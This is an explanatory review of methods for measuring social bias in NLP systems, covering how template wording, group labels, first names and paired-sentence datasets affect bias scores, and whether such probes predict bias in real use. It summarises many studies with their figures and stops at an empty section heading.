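An inference system judges whether one sentence follows from another. "The doctor bought a bagel" neither proves nor rules out "The man bought a bagel", so the right answer is always "neutral". The measure in the table compares the model's average confidence in that answer for women and men.

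Rewordings with opposite biases can average out to almost nothing, so the 81% drop doesn't necessarily mean that the original template exaggerated the bias. When Seshadri and colleagues instead compared how often the model answered "neutral", the gap was −0.114 with the original template and 0.175 with a passive version, a larger bias in the opposite direction.

Results varied even more in the missing-word test. The original template was "{target} is {trait}". Changing "is" to "was" raised the share of negative traits linked more to men from 21% to 71%, while changing it to "can be described as" lowered the share to 3%. In the toxicity test, one of the five templates supplied about 95% of the sentences, so the total mostly reflects that template.

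### Rebuilding two test sets

In *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022) made similar changes to two existing test sets and tested five models on each. One was Winogender, the set of hand-written sentences about people in different jobs. The researchers replaced words with near-synonyms, or added an adjective or a clause such as "who just returned from the beach". The table gives the percentage of sentence pairs in which a model linked "he" and "she" to different people.

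| Version of Winogender | SpanBERT | UnifiedQA small | UnifiedQA base | UnifiedQA large | Longformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.8 | 5.8 | 16.7 | 15.4 | 9.2 |
| Synonyms | 7.9 | 7.5 | 17.9 | 15.8 | 12.1 |
| Clause after the job | 4.5 | 5.5 | 14.8 | 23.5 | 10.1 |
| Clause after the other person | 10.3 | 8.0 | 15.0 | 15.8 | 8.8 |
| Adjective after the job | 4.9 | 5.4 | 15.6 | 25.5 | 9.8 |

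The large UnifiedQA model looks slightly less biased than the base model on the original sentences, but much more biased when a clause is added after the job. Smaller differences in the table are weak evidence, because the original set has only 240 pairs of "he" and "she" sentences. For example, SpanBERT's increase from 5.8% to 7.9% with synonyms amounts to five pairs.

The other set was BiasNLI, the source of the doctor and bagel sentences. Its score is the percentage of "neutral" answers, so a higher score means less bias. When Selvam and colleagues made both sentences negative ("did not buy a bagel"), the score of one older model, ELMo-DA, fell from 41.6% to 13.4%, while that of a RoBERTa model rose from 15.3% to 20.0%, reversing their ranking. The paper calls ELMo-DA's drop a reduction in bias, but by the paper's own definition a lower score means more bias. The drop may not reflect social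 bias, since a model that mishandles "not" would lose points even if it treated men and women identically.

Results varied even without rewording. Selvam and colleagues rebuilt BiasNLI 100 times, each time with a random tenth of its 164 occupations. The scores of three of the five models overlapped so much that their ranking often depended on which occupations were chosen. Larger samples reduced the variation.

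### Templates compared with sentences from Wikipedia

Researchers can also use real sentences instead of templates. In *Using Natural Sentences for Understanding Biases in Language Models*, Alnegheimish, Guo and Sun (2022) collected descriptions of occupations from Wikipedia and cut them into prompts for GPT-2, such as "A tailor is a person who makes, repairs, or alters clothing professionally, where". They measured the difference between the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word, and compared the results with those from 17 short templates.

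Across four sizes of GPT-2, the average gap was 0.14 to 0.18 with the templates and 0.04 to 0.06 with the Wikipedia prompts. The gap for individual templates ranged from 0.006 for "The {job} wanted that" to 0.266 for "The {job} drove because". When Alnegheimish and colleagues replaced the job in the templates with "person", 56% to 77% of the gap remained, so much of it did not come from the jobs.

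These results show how much a template can affect the outcome, but they don't show that the Wikipedia prompts give a more accurate one. The gap depends on how likely any pronoun is to come next. GPT-2 gave "he" about twice the probability of "she" after both "The {job} wanted that" and "The {job} slept because", but the gap was 0.006 after the first and 0.132 after the second. A pronoun is less expected after "where", which could explain part of the smaller gap for the Wikipedia prompts. On those prompts, replacing the job with "person" left most of the gap in place or increased it in three of the four models.

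### Newer language models

Newer models are still sensitive to wording, though how much varies by model and task. In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whether they agreed with each of 200 stereotypes, wording the question in five equivalent ways. The answer changed at least once in 17.1% of the 1,600 pairs of model and stereotype.

Some of those changes would have happened even if the wording had stayed the same. On a smaller set, Gan and colleagues found that asking a question in three different wordings changed 10.5% of the answers, while asking it three times in the same wording changed 6.3%. The different wordings added about 4 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 1 to 7.5. Each model's overall rate of agreement with the stereotypes still varied by 5 to 14 points across the five wordings.

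Bias scores also depend on the instructions and layout of a question. Hida, Kaneko and Okazaki (2025), in *Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations*, tested 26 open models from 2024 or earlier on BBQ, a set of questions about short scenes. In one scene, a man and a woman are late for a meeting, and the model must say which is the secretary or that there is not enough information. The researchers changed only the instructions and the style of the answer letters. On gender questions where the scene did not give enough information, one small model's bias score moved by 22 points on a scale from −100 to 100. The model rankings from different formats had correlations between 0.43 and 0.77, where 1 would mean the same order.

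*Seeing Is Locating* (Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues, 2026) applied the rewording test to two models that choose among fixed labels. The models rated the intelligence of residents in 500 places around the world. Jev-1.14 gave lower ratings to places with higher infant mortality under all five wordings, with correlations from −0.72 to −0.76 when it saw only map coordinates. For GPT-6 Luna, the correlations ranged from −0.21 to −0.58, but they rest on very small differences in ratings between places. Reversing the rating scale raised GPT-6 Luna's refusals from 10% to 61%.

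None of these studies tests sentiment analysis. The most direct evidence for that task is still the 13 changed verdicts from 2022, which come from one type of model.

### Why the results change

The bias may depend on context. A system could treat men and women alike in sentences where they tell a story but differently in sentences where they cause a feeling. Two templates would then give different results, and both would be correct, because they test different situations.

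It is often hard to tell whether rewording a sentence has changed the situation it describes. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Unmasking Style Sensitivity*, give an example in which GPT-2 gave a stereotype a higher probability when it was about Latinos than when it was about Asians. Adding "It's important to acknowledge that" reversed the order. The researchers treat this opening as neutral, but it changes the content by presenting the stereotype as a fact. They checked their informal rewrites more strictly, keeping only those that three people agreed had the same meaning as the original. Informal style still lowered bias scores by up to 8.33% in one model.

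Results can also vary at random, as Gan and colleagues showed by repeating questions. Variation between repeated runs cannot explain the results for RoBERTa, because a trained classifier normally gives a sentence the same score every time. But retraining it from a different random start can change the gaps between groups, as Seshadri and colleagues note from earlier research.

The way answers are scored may also exaggerate how much results depend on wording. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) reports that results on general tests varied much less across prompts when a language model judged the answers. That may matter for chat models that answer in free text, but not for a sentiment system that returns a score.

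A model's answers can be consistent across wordings and still be biased. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) tried 54 versions of their prompts in *To Compare, or Not to Compare* and found that telling models to reason step by step made the results vary less. But when the models had to choose between two groups, the same instruction usually made their preferences stronger. On gender questions from BBQ, gpt-oss-120B's preference for stereotypical answers rose from 0.02 to 0.23 on a scale from −1 to 1.

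### Using more templates and reporting the spread

Whatever the cause, a handful of templates cannot show how much results vary across wordings. Statisticians can treat the templates as random effects, meaning a random sample from all the templates the tester could have written. The score difference for pair i in template t is then

dₜᵢ = μ + uₜ + eₜᵢ,

where μ is the average gap across all such templates, uₜ is how far template t departs from that average, and eₜᵢ is the remaining variation between pairs. If uₜ and eₜᵢ have standard deviations σᵤ and σₑ, then with T templates and m pairs per template, the standard error of the estimated average is

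√(σᵤ² / T + σₑ² / (T × m)).

Adding pairs reduces only the second term. Suppose that σᵤ is 0.03 and σₑ is 0.10:

| Templates | Pairs per template | Total pairs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 220 | 1,540 | 0.012 |
| 7 | 2,200 | 15,400 | 0.011 |
| 70 | 22 | 1,540 | 0.004 |

Using ten times as many templates reduces the error by nearly two-thirds without adding any sentences, while using ten times as many pairs makes almost no difference.

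The tester should also report σᵤ, the spread of the gap across templates. If the average gap were 0.02 in favor of men, σᵤ were 0.03, and the template gaps followed a normal distribution, about a quarter of the templates would favor women. A reworded template that favored women would then be consistent with the average result.

The formula assumes that the templates are a random sample, but a few paraphrases by one person are not. Gan and colleagues instead define a large set of conditions in advance and estimate the average over that set. Their set has 360 templates, which also vary the task, the role given to the model and the tone. With 200 answers per model, tests that used a single template had a mean error of 10.6 percentage points in estimating the full average. Spreading the 200 answers at random across the whole set reduced the error to 1.9 points and the share of model pairs ranked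 in the wrong order from 20.6% to 4.8%.

### Which uses survive

A system that gives different labels to a valid pair of sentences has failed on that pair, whatever other templates the test uses and even if the system passes on a paraphrase. Paraphrases can help a developer find out how far the fault extends.

A small set of sentences can therefore show that a system has a bias, but not that it has none. Selvam and colleagues point out that Winogender was intended for that limited purpose, although developers have since used it to compare models.

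Rankings from a few templates are reliable only when the models' scores differ widely. In Gan and colleagues' test with five wordings, GPT-OSS 20B had the lowest rate of agreement with stereotypes with all five, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranged from third to sixth place.

Fixed limits have the same weakness. A developer who accepted a toxicity model only if its FNED was below 2 would approve Seshadri and colleagues' model on the original templates, where it scored 1.22, and reject it on the reworded ones, where it averaged 2.77.

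## What a swapped name or group label changes besides the group

Every bias probe depends on the assumption that swapping a sensitive term changes the person's group and nothing else that should affect the output. Raters can check the rest of the sentence for stray changes, such as paintings being called "vibrant" in only one version, but the swapped term itself may change more than the group. A group label may be rare in ordinary writing, and a first name may suggest a person's age or income.

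### Labels for groups that usually go unnamed

American writers often mention that a president or a CEO is Black, but seldom that one is White. Linguists call a group unmarked if writers usually leave it unstated. A template has to include the group label, so it produces phrases such as "a White cartoonist", which few people would write.

Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026), in *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, tested how language models handle such phrases. They used three sets of sentences, each with labels for six racial groups.

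| Probe | Content | Sentences | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Templates by Czarnowska and colleagues | 3,300 | A third each positive, neutral and negative |
| NS-Prompts | Job descriptions from Wikipedia | 48,840 | All neutral |
| Regard | Statements that put a person in a good or bad light | 5,555 | 35% positive, 22% neutral, 44% negative |

The researchers trained each of 11 language models five times to classify sentiment. For each group, they measured how often a model wrongly labeled a sentence negative, then subtracted the average rate across the six groups. They did the same for wrong positive labels.

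On the Amazon sentences, most models wrongly labeled text about White people negative significantly more often than average, and all of them wrongly labeled it positive less often. On the job descriptions, all the models again wrongly labeled text about White people positive less often, but several wrongly labeled it negative at close to the average rate. The gaps on the Regard sentences were smaller. Text about African Americans often showed a similar pattern.

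The White group had the highest or lowest rate of wrong negative labels in 58% of the comparisons, and the highest or lowest rate of wrong positive labels in all of them. If all six groups were equally likely to rank highest or lowest, each would do so in 33% of the comparisons.

To check whether the training had caused this, Kohankhaki and colleagues gave the Amazon sentences to six models without training them for the task. They tried a plain question, nine worked examples, and an instruction to reason step by step. The same pattern appeared in most of these settings, though the results were noisier, and in models whose accuracy ranged from 43% to 92%. In a further test, it also appeared in sentences about heterosexual people and, less consistently, men, two groups that writers usually leave unstated.

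Kohankhaki and colleagues conclude that the gaps probably reflect a mismatch between the templates and the models' training text, not a real bias against White people. If they are right, a probe can even get the direction of a bias wrong. Suppose that a system gave these invented scores:

| Sentence | Score |
|---|---|
| The CEO spoke first. | 0.40 |
| The White CEO spoke first. | 0.20 |
| The Black CEO spoke first. | 0.30 |

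In a probe that compared the last two sentences, the system would appear to favor Black CEOs. But if writers mention race only when the CEO is Black, the system would give White CEOs 0.40 and Black CEOs 0.30 in real text.

Kohankhaki and colleagues therefore suggest testing the unlabeled sentence as well. It only approximates a sentence about a White CEO, because some unlabeled CEOs in the training text belong to other groups.

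### Other explanations for the White result

An unfamiliar phrase might make a model less accurate, but that alone does not explain why the errors were mostly in the negative direction. Part of the reason may be the contexts in which people do write "White man". *The Pile* (2021), which describes a large text collection for training language models, reports that words near phrases such as "black man" and "white woman" had negative sentiment on average for every racial group, perhaps because news reports use these phrases to describe suspects. The average was lowest for Black people, followed by White people, and higher for Asian and Hispanic people. Such contexts could explain why a model rates White people below Asian people, but not why it would rate them below Black people.

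The choice of labels may also affect the results. The sentence counts imply that the probes used one label each for White and Asian people, three for American Indians and two for each of the other groups. An average over several labels varies less than the result for a single label, so a group with one label is more likely to rank highest or lowest. "White" is also a color, and a quirk in how models process that word could appear in every model and probe. The results for heterosexual people and men make this less likely to be the whole explanation.

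Some of the outputs counted as errors may be reasonable. One Amazon template, labeled positive, is "It was a splendid show of {race} heritage". With "White" in the blank, it sounds like praise for a white nationalist rally, and a reader could reasonably call it negative. This can't explain the errors on the job descriptions, which contain nothing similar.

To test their explanation directly, Kohankhaki and colleagues would have to train a language model from scratch on text that names every group with equal consistency. They left this to future work because of the cost. Their results are good evidence that racial labels can distort a probe, but weaker evidence about the cause.

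Newer models may have less of this problem. For wrong negative labels, the average difference between the highest and lowest groups was 21 percentage points for Llama 2 13B and 2 for the newer Llama 3 8B. But Mistral 7B, another of the newer models, had a difference of 14 points for wrong positive labels, close to the highest of the 11 models. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

### What a first name signals

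Names avoid the problem of unusual labels, but they suggest more than group membership. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's resume experiment, for example, employers may have reacted to the social class a name suggested as well as to race.

*Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022) drew on five studies with a total of 11,530 participants and found that people infer both race or ethnicity and social class from a name. Choosing names that clearly signal race can make it even harder to separate the two. Gaddis (2017) found that people are less likely to perceive names such as Jalen and Nia, which highly educated Black mothers choose more often, as Black than names such as DaShawn and Tanisha. A tester who keeps only the names that people reliably recognize as Black will therefore tend to drop the ones that suggest educated parents.

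Names also go in and out of fashion, so they suggest a person's age. Johfre (2020), in *What Age Is in a Name?*, notes that earlier researchers had tested whether names signaled race, and in one case class, but not age. Some names also suggest a religion or a country.

In *An empirical justification for the use of racially distinctive names*, Butler and Homola defend the use of names in experiments. They used public records and an audit with many aliases to test whether people respond to the race a name suggests or to something else. Even if people respond mainly to race, a language model might not, because it processes names in ways people don't.

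A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Common names are often a single token, while rarer ones are split into several. *Nichelle and Nancy* (An and Rudinger, 2023) examined 5,748 first names from US voter files and found that White names and men's names were more likely than others to be a single token in BERT. A test that compares White and Black names may therefore also compare single-token names with names split into several tokens.

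To separate these effects, An and Rudinger chose 686 names, with up to 30 for each combination of race, gender and number of tokens. They inserted the names into multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations and measured how often the model chose a wrong answer containing a particular word. When the person in the question was called Nichelle, the model chose wrong answers containing "violent" in 183 of 5,457 cases (3.4%). They repeated this for hundreds of words to build a profile of these rates for each name.

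The researchers then used a simple program to predict from a name's profile which of two groups it came from. If the model had treated both groups alike, the program would have been right about half the time. For BERT, it was right almost every time with nearly all pairs of groups. Among names of the same gender, race made a difference when the number of tokens was the same, and the number of tokens made a difference when race was the same. The results for RoBERTa and GPT-2 were similar but weaker.

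These profiles show that the model treated the names differently, but not that it treated one group worse. Names with fewer tokens tend to be more common, and An and Rudinger did not hold frequency constant, so part of the apparent effect of token count could come from how often the model had seen each name.

### Balancing a list of names

A tester can reduce these problems by matching names on the other things they signal. *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* (2023) introduces a public database of 1,000 first names rated for perceived race, 336 of which are also rated on 26 social and personal characteristics. These characteristics vary widely even among names of the same race and gender, so a tester may be able to find names from different groups that match on them.

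The tester should count tokens separately for each model. "Nancy" is one token in BERT but two in RoBERTa and GPT-2, so a name list with balanced token counts in one model may be unbalanced in another.

If exact matches are hard to find, the tester can use many names and estimate the effects together. For a name n, the average score would be

sₙ = α + β × groupₙ + γ × classₙ + δ × ageₙ + λ × tokensₙ + eₙ,

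where groupₙ is 1 for one group and 0 for the other, class and age are people's ratings of the name, and eₙ is the remaining variation. The coefficient β estimates the gap between groups for names that are alike in the other respects. A measure of how common each name is could be added in the same way.

The tester should report the unadjusted gap too. Suppose Black names scored 0.06 lower on average, but only 0.02 lower after the adjustment. The other 0.04 would still affect people with those names, who are mostly Black, whether the system responds to race, class or tokens. An and Rudinger similarly conclude that a system will remain unfair unless its developers address both the demographic and token effects.

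Even a well-balanced list of names cannot represent a whole group. According to Gaddis, most Black parents do not give their children distinctively Black names, so a test that uses such names shows how a system handles text about a minority of Black people.

### Age without the word "old"

Writers can also indicate a group without a name or label, for instance by mentioning a pension or a grandchild. In *Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, Díaz, Johnson and colleagues (2018) tested 15 sentiment tools for age bias using both explicit and indirect cues.

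For the explicit test, they took 121 sentences containing "old", "older" or "oldest" from a community of older bloggers and changed the word to its "young" counterpart. For tools that rely on word lists and whose developers had not validated them on social media, the ratio of positive to neutral scores was 1.66 times as high with "young", which they describe more loosely as being 66% more likely to get a positive score. For tools that learn from labeled text and also had not been validated on social media, the ratio was 1.66 × 0.59 ≈ 0.98 times as high, or no advantage for "young". Tested individually, 4 of the 15 tools gave significantly more positive scores to the "young" sentences.

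For the implicit test, the researchers used word embeddings to find "older" and "younger" versions of 500 common adjectives. In one embedding, the older version of "stubborn" was "obstinate" and the younger version was "courageous". The researchers then put these words into sentences such as "The … person wrote an amazing novel". Compared with a closely related control word, the younger adjectives made a positive score significantly more likely in 9 of the 15 tools, and the older ones made it less likely in 12.

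The higher counts do not show that implicit bias was more widespread. Each tool scored 135,000 sentences in this test and only 242 in the explicit one, so a much smaller effect could reach significance. Across all the tools, the ratio of positive to neutral scores changed by only about 9% in each direction. A sentiment tool should also rate "courageous" more positively than "obstinate", so the age bias in that example is in the embedding, which linked youth with the more flattering word, and not in the tool.

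Díaz and colleagues also tried to correct a classifier trained on tweets. With the original training data, it rated 23 more of 169 sentences positive when they contained "young" instead of "old". After they removed every training tweet that contained either word, the difference fell to 2. A probe that swapped "old" for "young" would then show almost no bias. The researchers note that their method does not address stereotypes or coded language, so the classifier might still respond to other signs of age.

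Implicit cues can also distort the results of a test that swaps explicit group labels. In one pair from BTC-SAM, the tool by Kardkovács and colleagues, an elderly couple sip tea on their porch in a scene "reminiscent of a bygone era". The other version replaces them with a "teenager couple". More than one sentiment system scored the two versions differently, but that could be because teenagers don't fit the scene.

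### Pairs that deserve different answers

Swapping a name or group label sometimes changes the right answer. "That's so gay" is a common insult online, while "That's so straight" is not, so a toxicity detector should not have to give them the same score. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* calls such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals and warns that requiring equal scores for them can harm the more vulnerable group.

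The paper describes a toxicity model trained with a penalty for any difference between the scores of a comment and its altered versions. For harmless comments, the average difference fell from 0.14 to 0.002. But the new model missed 83 toxic comments that the original had caught, all of which contained identity terms. One of the researchers judged that 27 of these (33%) had an asymmetric counterpart. The new model also corrected 20 of the original's mistakes, none of which involved an asymmetric pair.

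Because asymmetric pairs are more likely among toxic comments, the researchers also tried applying the penalty only to harmless comments. This did not solve the problem, because the model learned to treat the identity terms as nearly interchangeable in all comments. The average difference for toxic comments fell from 0.241 to 0.029.

Harmless comments can also have asymmetric counterparts, as when a swap turns "black power" into "white power". Someone testing sentiment analysis can't easily avoid such pairs by leaving out one class of text, because the pairs may not be concentrated in the negative sentences. Names can cause a similar problem in tasks that depend on facts. An and Rudinger give the example of asking when Adam Smith and Bessie Smith were born, since the correct answers differ (1723 and 1894).

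### An audit of four paired datasets

In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) examined how often such problems occur in four well-known datasets of paired sentences. CrowS-Pairs mostly changes the group in a stereotype, while StereoSet keeps the group and changes what the sentence attributes to it. WinoBias and Winogender change a pronoun. Four of the researchers checked about 100 pairs from each part of the datasets, and 120 from Winogender.

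| Dataset | Pairs with no faults | Pairs with no faults or only basic ones |
|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, change within a sentence | 6% | 10% |
| StereoSet, change of the next sentence | 0% | 9% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 3% | 7% |
| WinoBias, grammar gives the answer | 38% | 48% |
| WinoBias, answer requires knowledge | 22% | 28% |
| Winogender | 58% | 59% |

Basic faults include spelling mistakes and changing several things at once. Correcting them would make few pairs usable, because most had deeper problems. Some swaps in CrowS-Pairs, for example, compare groups of different kinds. A partial search of the whole dataset found "poor" changed to "white" 18 times, "Jew" to "white" 12 times and "Mexicans" to "Christians" once.

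An editor separately counted each type of fault in the same samples. In CrowS-Pairs, he found 33 pairs that did not contrast a stereotype with a less stereotypical statement, 30 with unnatural wording, 11 that named a group that usually goes unstated, and 7 that used a name or other signal instead of stating the group. Blodgett and colleagues point out that nobody had tested whether the names in these pairs were comparable or reliably signaled a group.

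The editor recorded only seven faults in the Winogender sample, although the researchers had judged 42% of its pairs faulty. He did not count every type of fault, but such a large gap suggests that the results depend heavily on who judges the pairs.

The audit was about stereotypes, so some of its criteria matter less for sentiment analysis, but a mismatched pair is a problem for either purpose. Faulty pairs may be one reason CrowS-Pairs produced more violations than BTC-SAM's sentences for most types of bias.

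### Changing a word and changing a life

Even a perfect word swap differs from what causal theories of fairness mean by a counterfactual. Kusner and colleagues proposed such a theory in 2017. Let A be a person's group, x everything known about the person, and Ŷ the system's prediction. The system is counterfactually fair if, for every outcome y and every other group a′,

P(Ŷ[A←a] = y | x, a) = P(Ŷ[A←a′] = y | x, a).

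The notation A←a′ means setting a person's group to a′ and letting everything the group influences change as well. To calculate the result, a researcher needs a causal model of how the group affects the rest of the person's life.

A bias probe might change "Maria returned to nursing after five years at home with her children" by replacing "Maria" with "Mark" and "her" with "his". But if the same person had been a man, he might not have become a nurse or spent five years at home. A system that gives low scores to any mention of a career break would score both sentences the same and pass the probe. It could still fail the causal test if being a woman had made the break more likely.

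Some social scientists doubt that the causal question makes sense for race. If race partly consists of the social conditions that come with it, a researcher can't change a person's race as if it were a single variable. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* argues that a word swap avoids this difficulty because it changes only the text, not anyone's identity. The tester can make the change exactly and observe what the system does.

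If a score drops when "Tanisha" replaces "Nancy", the system responds to the name in that sentence, whatever the reason. To argue that it responds to race, the tester needs other evidence, such as similar gaps when using balanced name lists, when comparing sentences that contain racial labels with an unlabeled sentence, and when using indirect cues. If the gap appears with only one kind of cue, the tester should report it as a response to that cue.

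## Whether probe results match unequal treatment in real use

A violation on a valid pair proves that a system can react to the sensitive term, but a test that finds no violations covers only the sentences tried. Suppose a system passes on 1,000 pairs drawn at random from a generator's output. If the true violation rate were 0.3%, a sample of that size would contain no violations only about 5% of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the tester can be fairly confident that the rate is no higher than 0.3%. This limit applies only to sentences from the same generator, not to the emails that customers write.

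Results often weaken outside the test sentences. For example, retraining on ASTRAEA's output removed a smaller share of the violations on hand-written sentences than on sentences generated by its grammar. To find out whether a probe predicts anything about real use, researchers need to compare its results with a second measurement that is closer to real use.

### Templates rewritten as tweets

The most direct comparison for sentiment analysis comes from Quiroga, Bravo-Marquez and Barriere (2025), in *Adapting Bias Evaluation to Domain Contexts using Generative Models*. They started with the 144 sentence frames of the Equity Evaluation Corpus and 864 toxicity templates from Dixon and colleagues' Identity Phrase Templates Test Set. They gave a language model 15 tweets, or 15 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, and had it rewrite each template in the same style, keeping the meaning and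 emotion and using the name exactly once. In the paper's example, "Mary is angry" becomes "Mary is losing it fr" ("for real").

For the estimate from real data, software searched for texts that mention a name. It found only 475 among 8,851 tweets and 1,101 among 20,000 Wikipedia comments, of which the researchers kept 388. They replaced the name in each text with 50 common names from each of 38 countries and ran the results through five sentiment systems and five toxicity classifiers. Each country then received the value

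1 − |average score with the country's names − average score for all countries|.

This gives 38 values for the real texts and 38 for each set of templates. If a set of templates measured the same bias as the real texts, its values would match theirs.

Probe results sometimes matched results from real texts poorly. In the worst cases, the correlation was 0.49 for the original Equity Evaluation Corpus and 0.24 for the original toxicity templates. Squaring these figures shows that the templates accounted for about 24% and 6% of the variation between countries. The rewritten templates consistently came closer to the real texts, especially for tweets, although the paper shows their results only in charts. They also came closer when the researchers compared men and women. But the errors were small to begin with. The charts for nationality go up to only about 0.01 for the Equity Evaluation Corpus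 and 0.04 for the toxicity templates.

A close match is less informative because the formula ignores direction. A country whose names score 0.01 above average gets the same value as one whose names score 0.01 below. Two sets of sentences could therefore produce the same 38 values even if the system favors different countries in each set.

The estimate from real data also comes from a probe, because Quiroga and colleagues swapped names in real tweets, much as BiasFinder does in film reviews. It therefore measures how the systems respond to names in realistic text, not how they treat people from 38 countries. The estimate leaves out about 95% of the texts because they had no usable name.

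It is unclear why the rewritten templates matched the tweets better. They were longer, with more slang and spelling mistakes, but their meaning may have changed too. The average similarity between originals and rewrites ranged from 0.51 to 0.72, where 1 means identical. The smaller Llama model put an average of 6.2 emojis in each imitation tweet, while real tweets averaged 0.37. Emojis express emotion, so the rewrites may have matched better partly because the strength of the feeling had changed. Nobody checked the meanings by hand, though the researchers call such checks essential. If people rated the emotion in each original and its rewrite, a tester could see whether the improvement remained for templates whose emotion had stayed the same.

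### Short tests and longer answers

Chat models allow a different comparison, because researchers can give them tasks that users actually request. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) compared short tests of gender bias, which they call "trick tests", with three writing tasks. One short test used WinoBias sentences and asked which person a pronoun referred to. Another gave the model a fragment such as "accountant is" and compared how likely male and female words were to come next. For the writing tasks, the models produced bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a certain job, profiles of imaginary product users, and reading exercises for people learning English.

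The researchers tested three sizes of Llama 2 and four of Google's Flan-PaLM, all from before 2025. Each model wrote 30 or 64 texts per task for each of 40 occupations. Software classified a text as being about a man or a woman by counting its pronouns. Let m be the share of an occupation's texts that are about men and f the share about women. Three measures then summarize the results:

- Neutrality is the average of |m − f| over all occupations.
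- Skew is the average of m − f.
- Stereotype is the average share of texts that fit the occupation's stereotype minus the share that contradict it.

If a model wrote only about female nurses and male mechanics, these two jobs would give a neutrality score of 1, the worst possible, but a skew of 0.

Among the three Llama models, the middle-sized one was the least biased on the short tests by all three measures. In the writing tasks, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons (neutrality in the reading exercises and skew in the bedtime stories), while picking a model at random would be expected to be right in three. In the later version of the paper, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025) report no significant correlation between results on the short tests and results on the longer texts.

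The study tested so few models that it could easily have missed a weak relationship. The writing tasks also gave conflicting results, which is a more serious problem for short tests. A model that wrote balanced bedtime stories did not necessarily write balanced reading exercises. If bias varies this much between uses, no single test can predict it in all of them, however realistic the test sentences are.

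### Hiring prompts with more detail

A short test can also miss a bias completely. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had language models decide whether to interview job applicants. They used real information technology resumes and changed the names to suggest a Black or white man or woman. Every prompt included one of four versions of an instruction not to discriminate.

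With a simple prompt, interview rates for Black and white applicants differed by less than about 2 percentage points in four open models. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With details about Meta, Mistral Small's gap rose from 2 to 11 points. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest gap was about 12 points when averaged over the four versions of the instruction, but gaps reached 15 points with particular versions. Whenever a gap appeared, it favored Black applicants over white ones and women over men. Bertrand and Mullainathan had found that employers favored white applicants over Black ones.

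The gaps stayed about the same when Karvonen and Marks removed all of Meta's language about diversity, which had seemed the obvious cause. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering eliminated the gap, but it returned when the researchers also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. One possible explanation is that a slight preference changes a yes-or-no answer only when the candidate is close to the borderline, and the added details may have changed how many candidates were.

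In another test, the researchers replaced applicants' names with a less direct signal of race, membership in a college's alumni network. Some open models favored applicants linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. The colleges also differ in prestige, so this alone doesn't prove that the models were responding to race. A further experiment gave stronger evidence. The researchers had identified a pattern of activity inside the models that distinguished Black from white people in a separate set of texts, and when they neutralized that pattern, the gap between the colleges shrank.

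These experiments still differ from real hiring, because the prompts usually had no detailed job description and no employer acted on the answers. But the experiments show that a developer who had tested only the simple prompt would have approved models that treated applicants differently once the prompt named a company.

### Bias inside a model and bias in its applications

Some tests are even further from real use, because they examine a model's internal representations without giving it a task. The best known is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). For gender and careers, it first calculates a score for each word w:

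s(w) = average similarity of w to male words − average similarity of w to female words.

Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The test then adds up s(w) for career words such as "salary" and subtracts the total for family words such as "home". A positive result means the career words are more closely associated with men than the family words are.

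Researchers had used WEAT to judge whether they had made embeddings fairer, assuming that fairer embeddings would make applications fairer. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested that assumption in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They made word2vec and fastText embeddings more or less biased, then used each version to train systems for coreference resolution in English and for hate speech detection in English and Spanish. Across hundreds of trained models, no correlation between WEAT scores and application bias held in every setting. Coreference with word2vec showed a moderate positive correlation, but coreference with fastText showed none, and some correlations for hate speech detection were negative.

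Even the unmodified embeddings led to opposite results. With fastText, the English hate speech detector's precision (the share of flagged tweets that were hateful) was 10 points higher for tweets about men than about women, but with word2vec it was 4 points lower.

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, found a much closer relationship for one of these tasks, coreference. They pointed out that the two measurements had often concerned different biases. One of the WEAT word lists was about school subjects, for example, while the coreference test was about jobs. They repeated the experiment with 45 sets of embeddings and took the WEAT words from the coreference test itself. The correlations for coreference rose from between −0.22 and 0.11 with the old word lists to between 0.83 and 0.91. For hate speech detection,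 the correlations remained weak even with matched words, ranging from −0.23 to 0.33.

Other strong correlations come from measurements that use the same data. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined an internal measure that had strongly predicted bias in an application when researchers calculated both from the same dataset. When they calculated the internal measure from WinoBias instead, it explained only 2.5% of the variation in that bias. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) compared four language models' built-in preferences between occupations with the answers the models gave when prompted. The correlation was at least 0.94 for every model, but both measurements used the same WinoBias sentences.

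A high correlation also doesn't mean that the amount of bias is the same. In the study by Sivakumar and colleagues, the larger Llama 3 model's average bias fell from 22% to 10% when the researchers prompted it, even though the occupations kept a similar order. A bias probe for sentiment analysis is closer to real use than WEAT because it runs the finished system. But its sentences can differ from a company's emails as much as WEAT's first word lists differed from the coreference test, so its results may not carry over.

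### From a score gap to a decision

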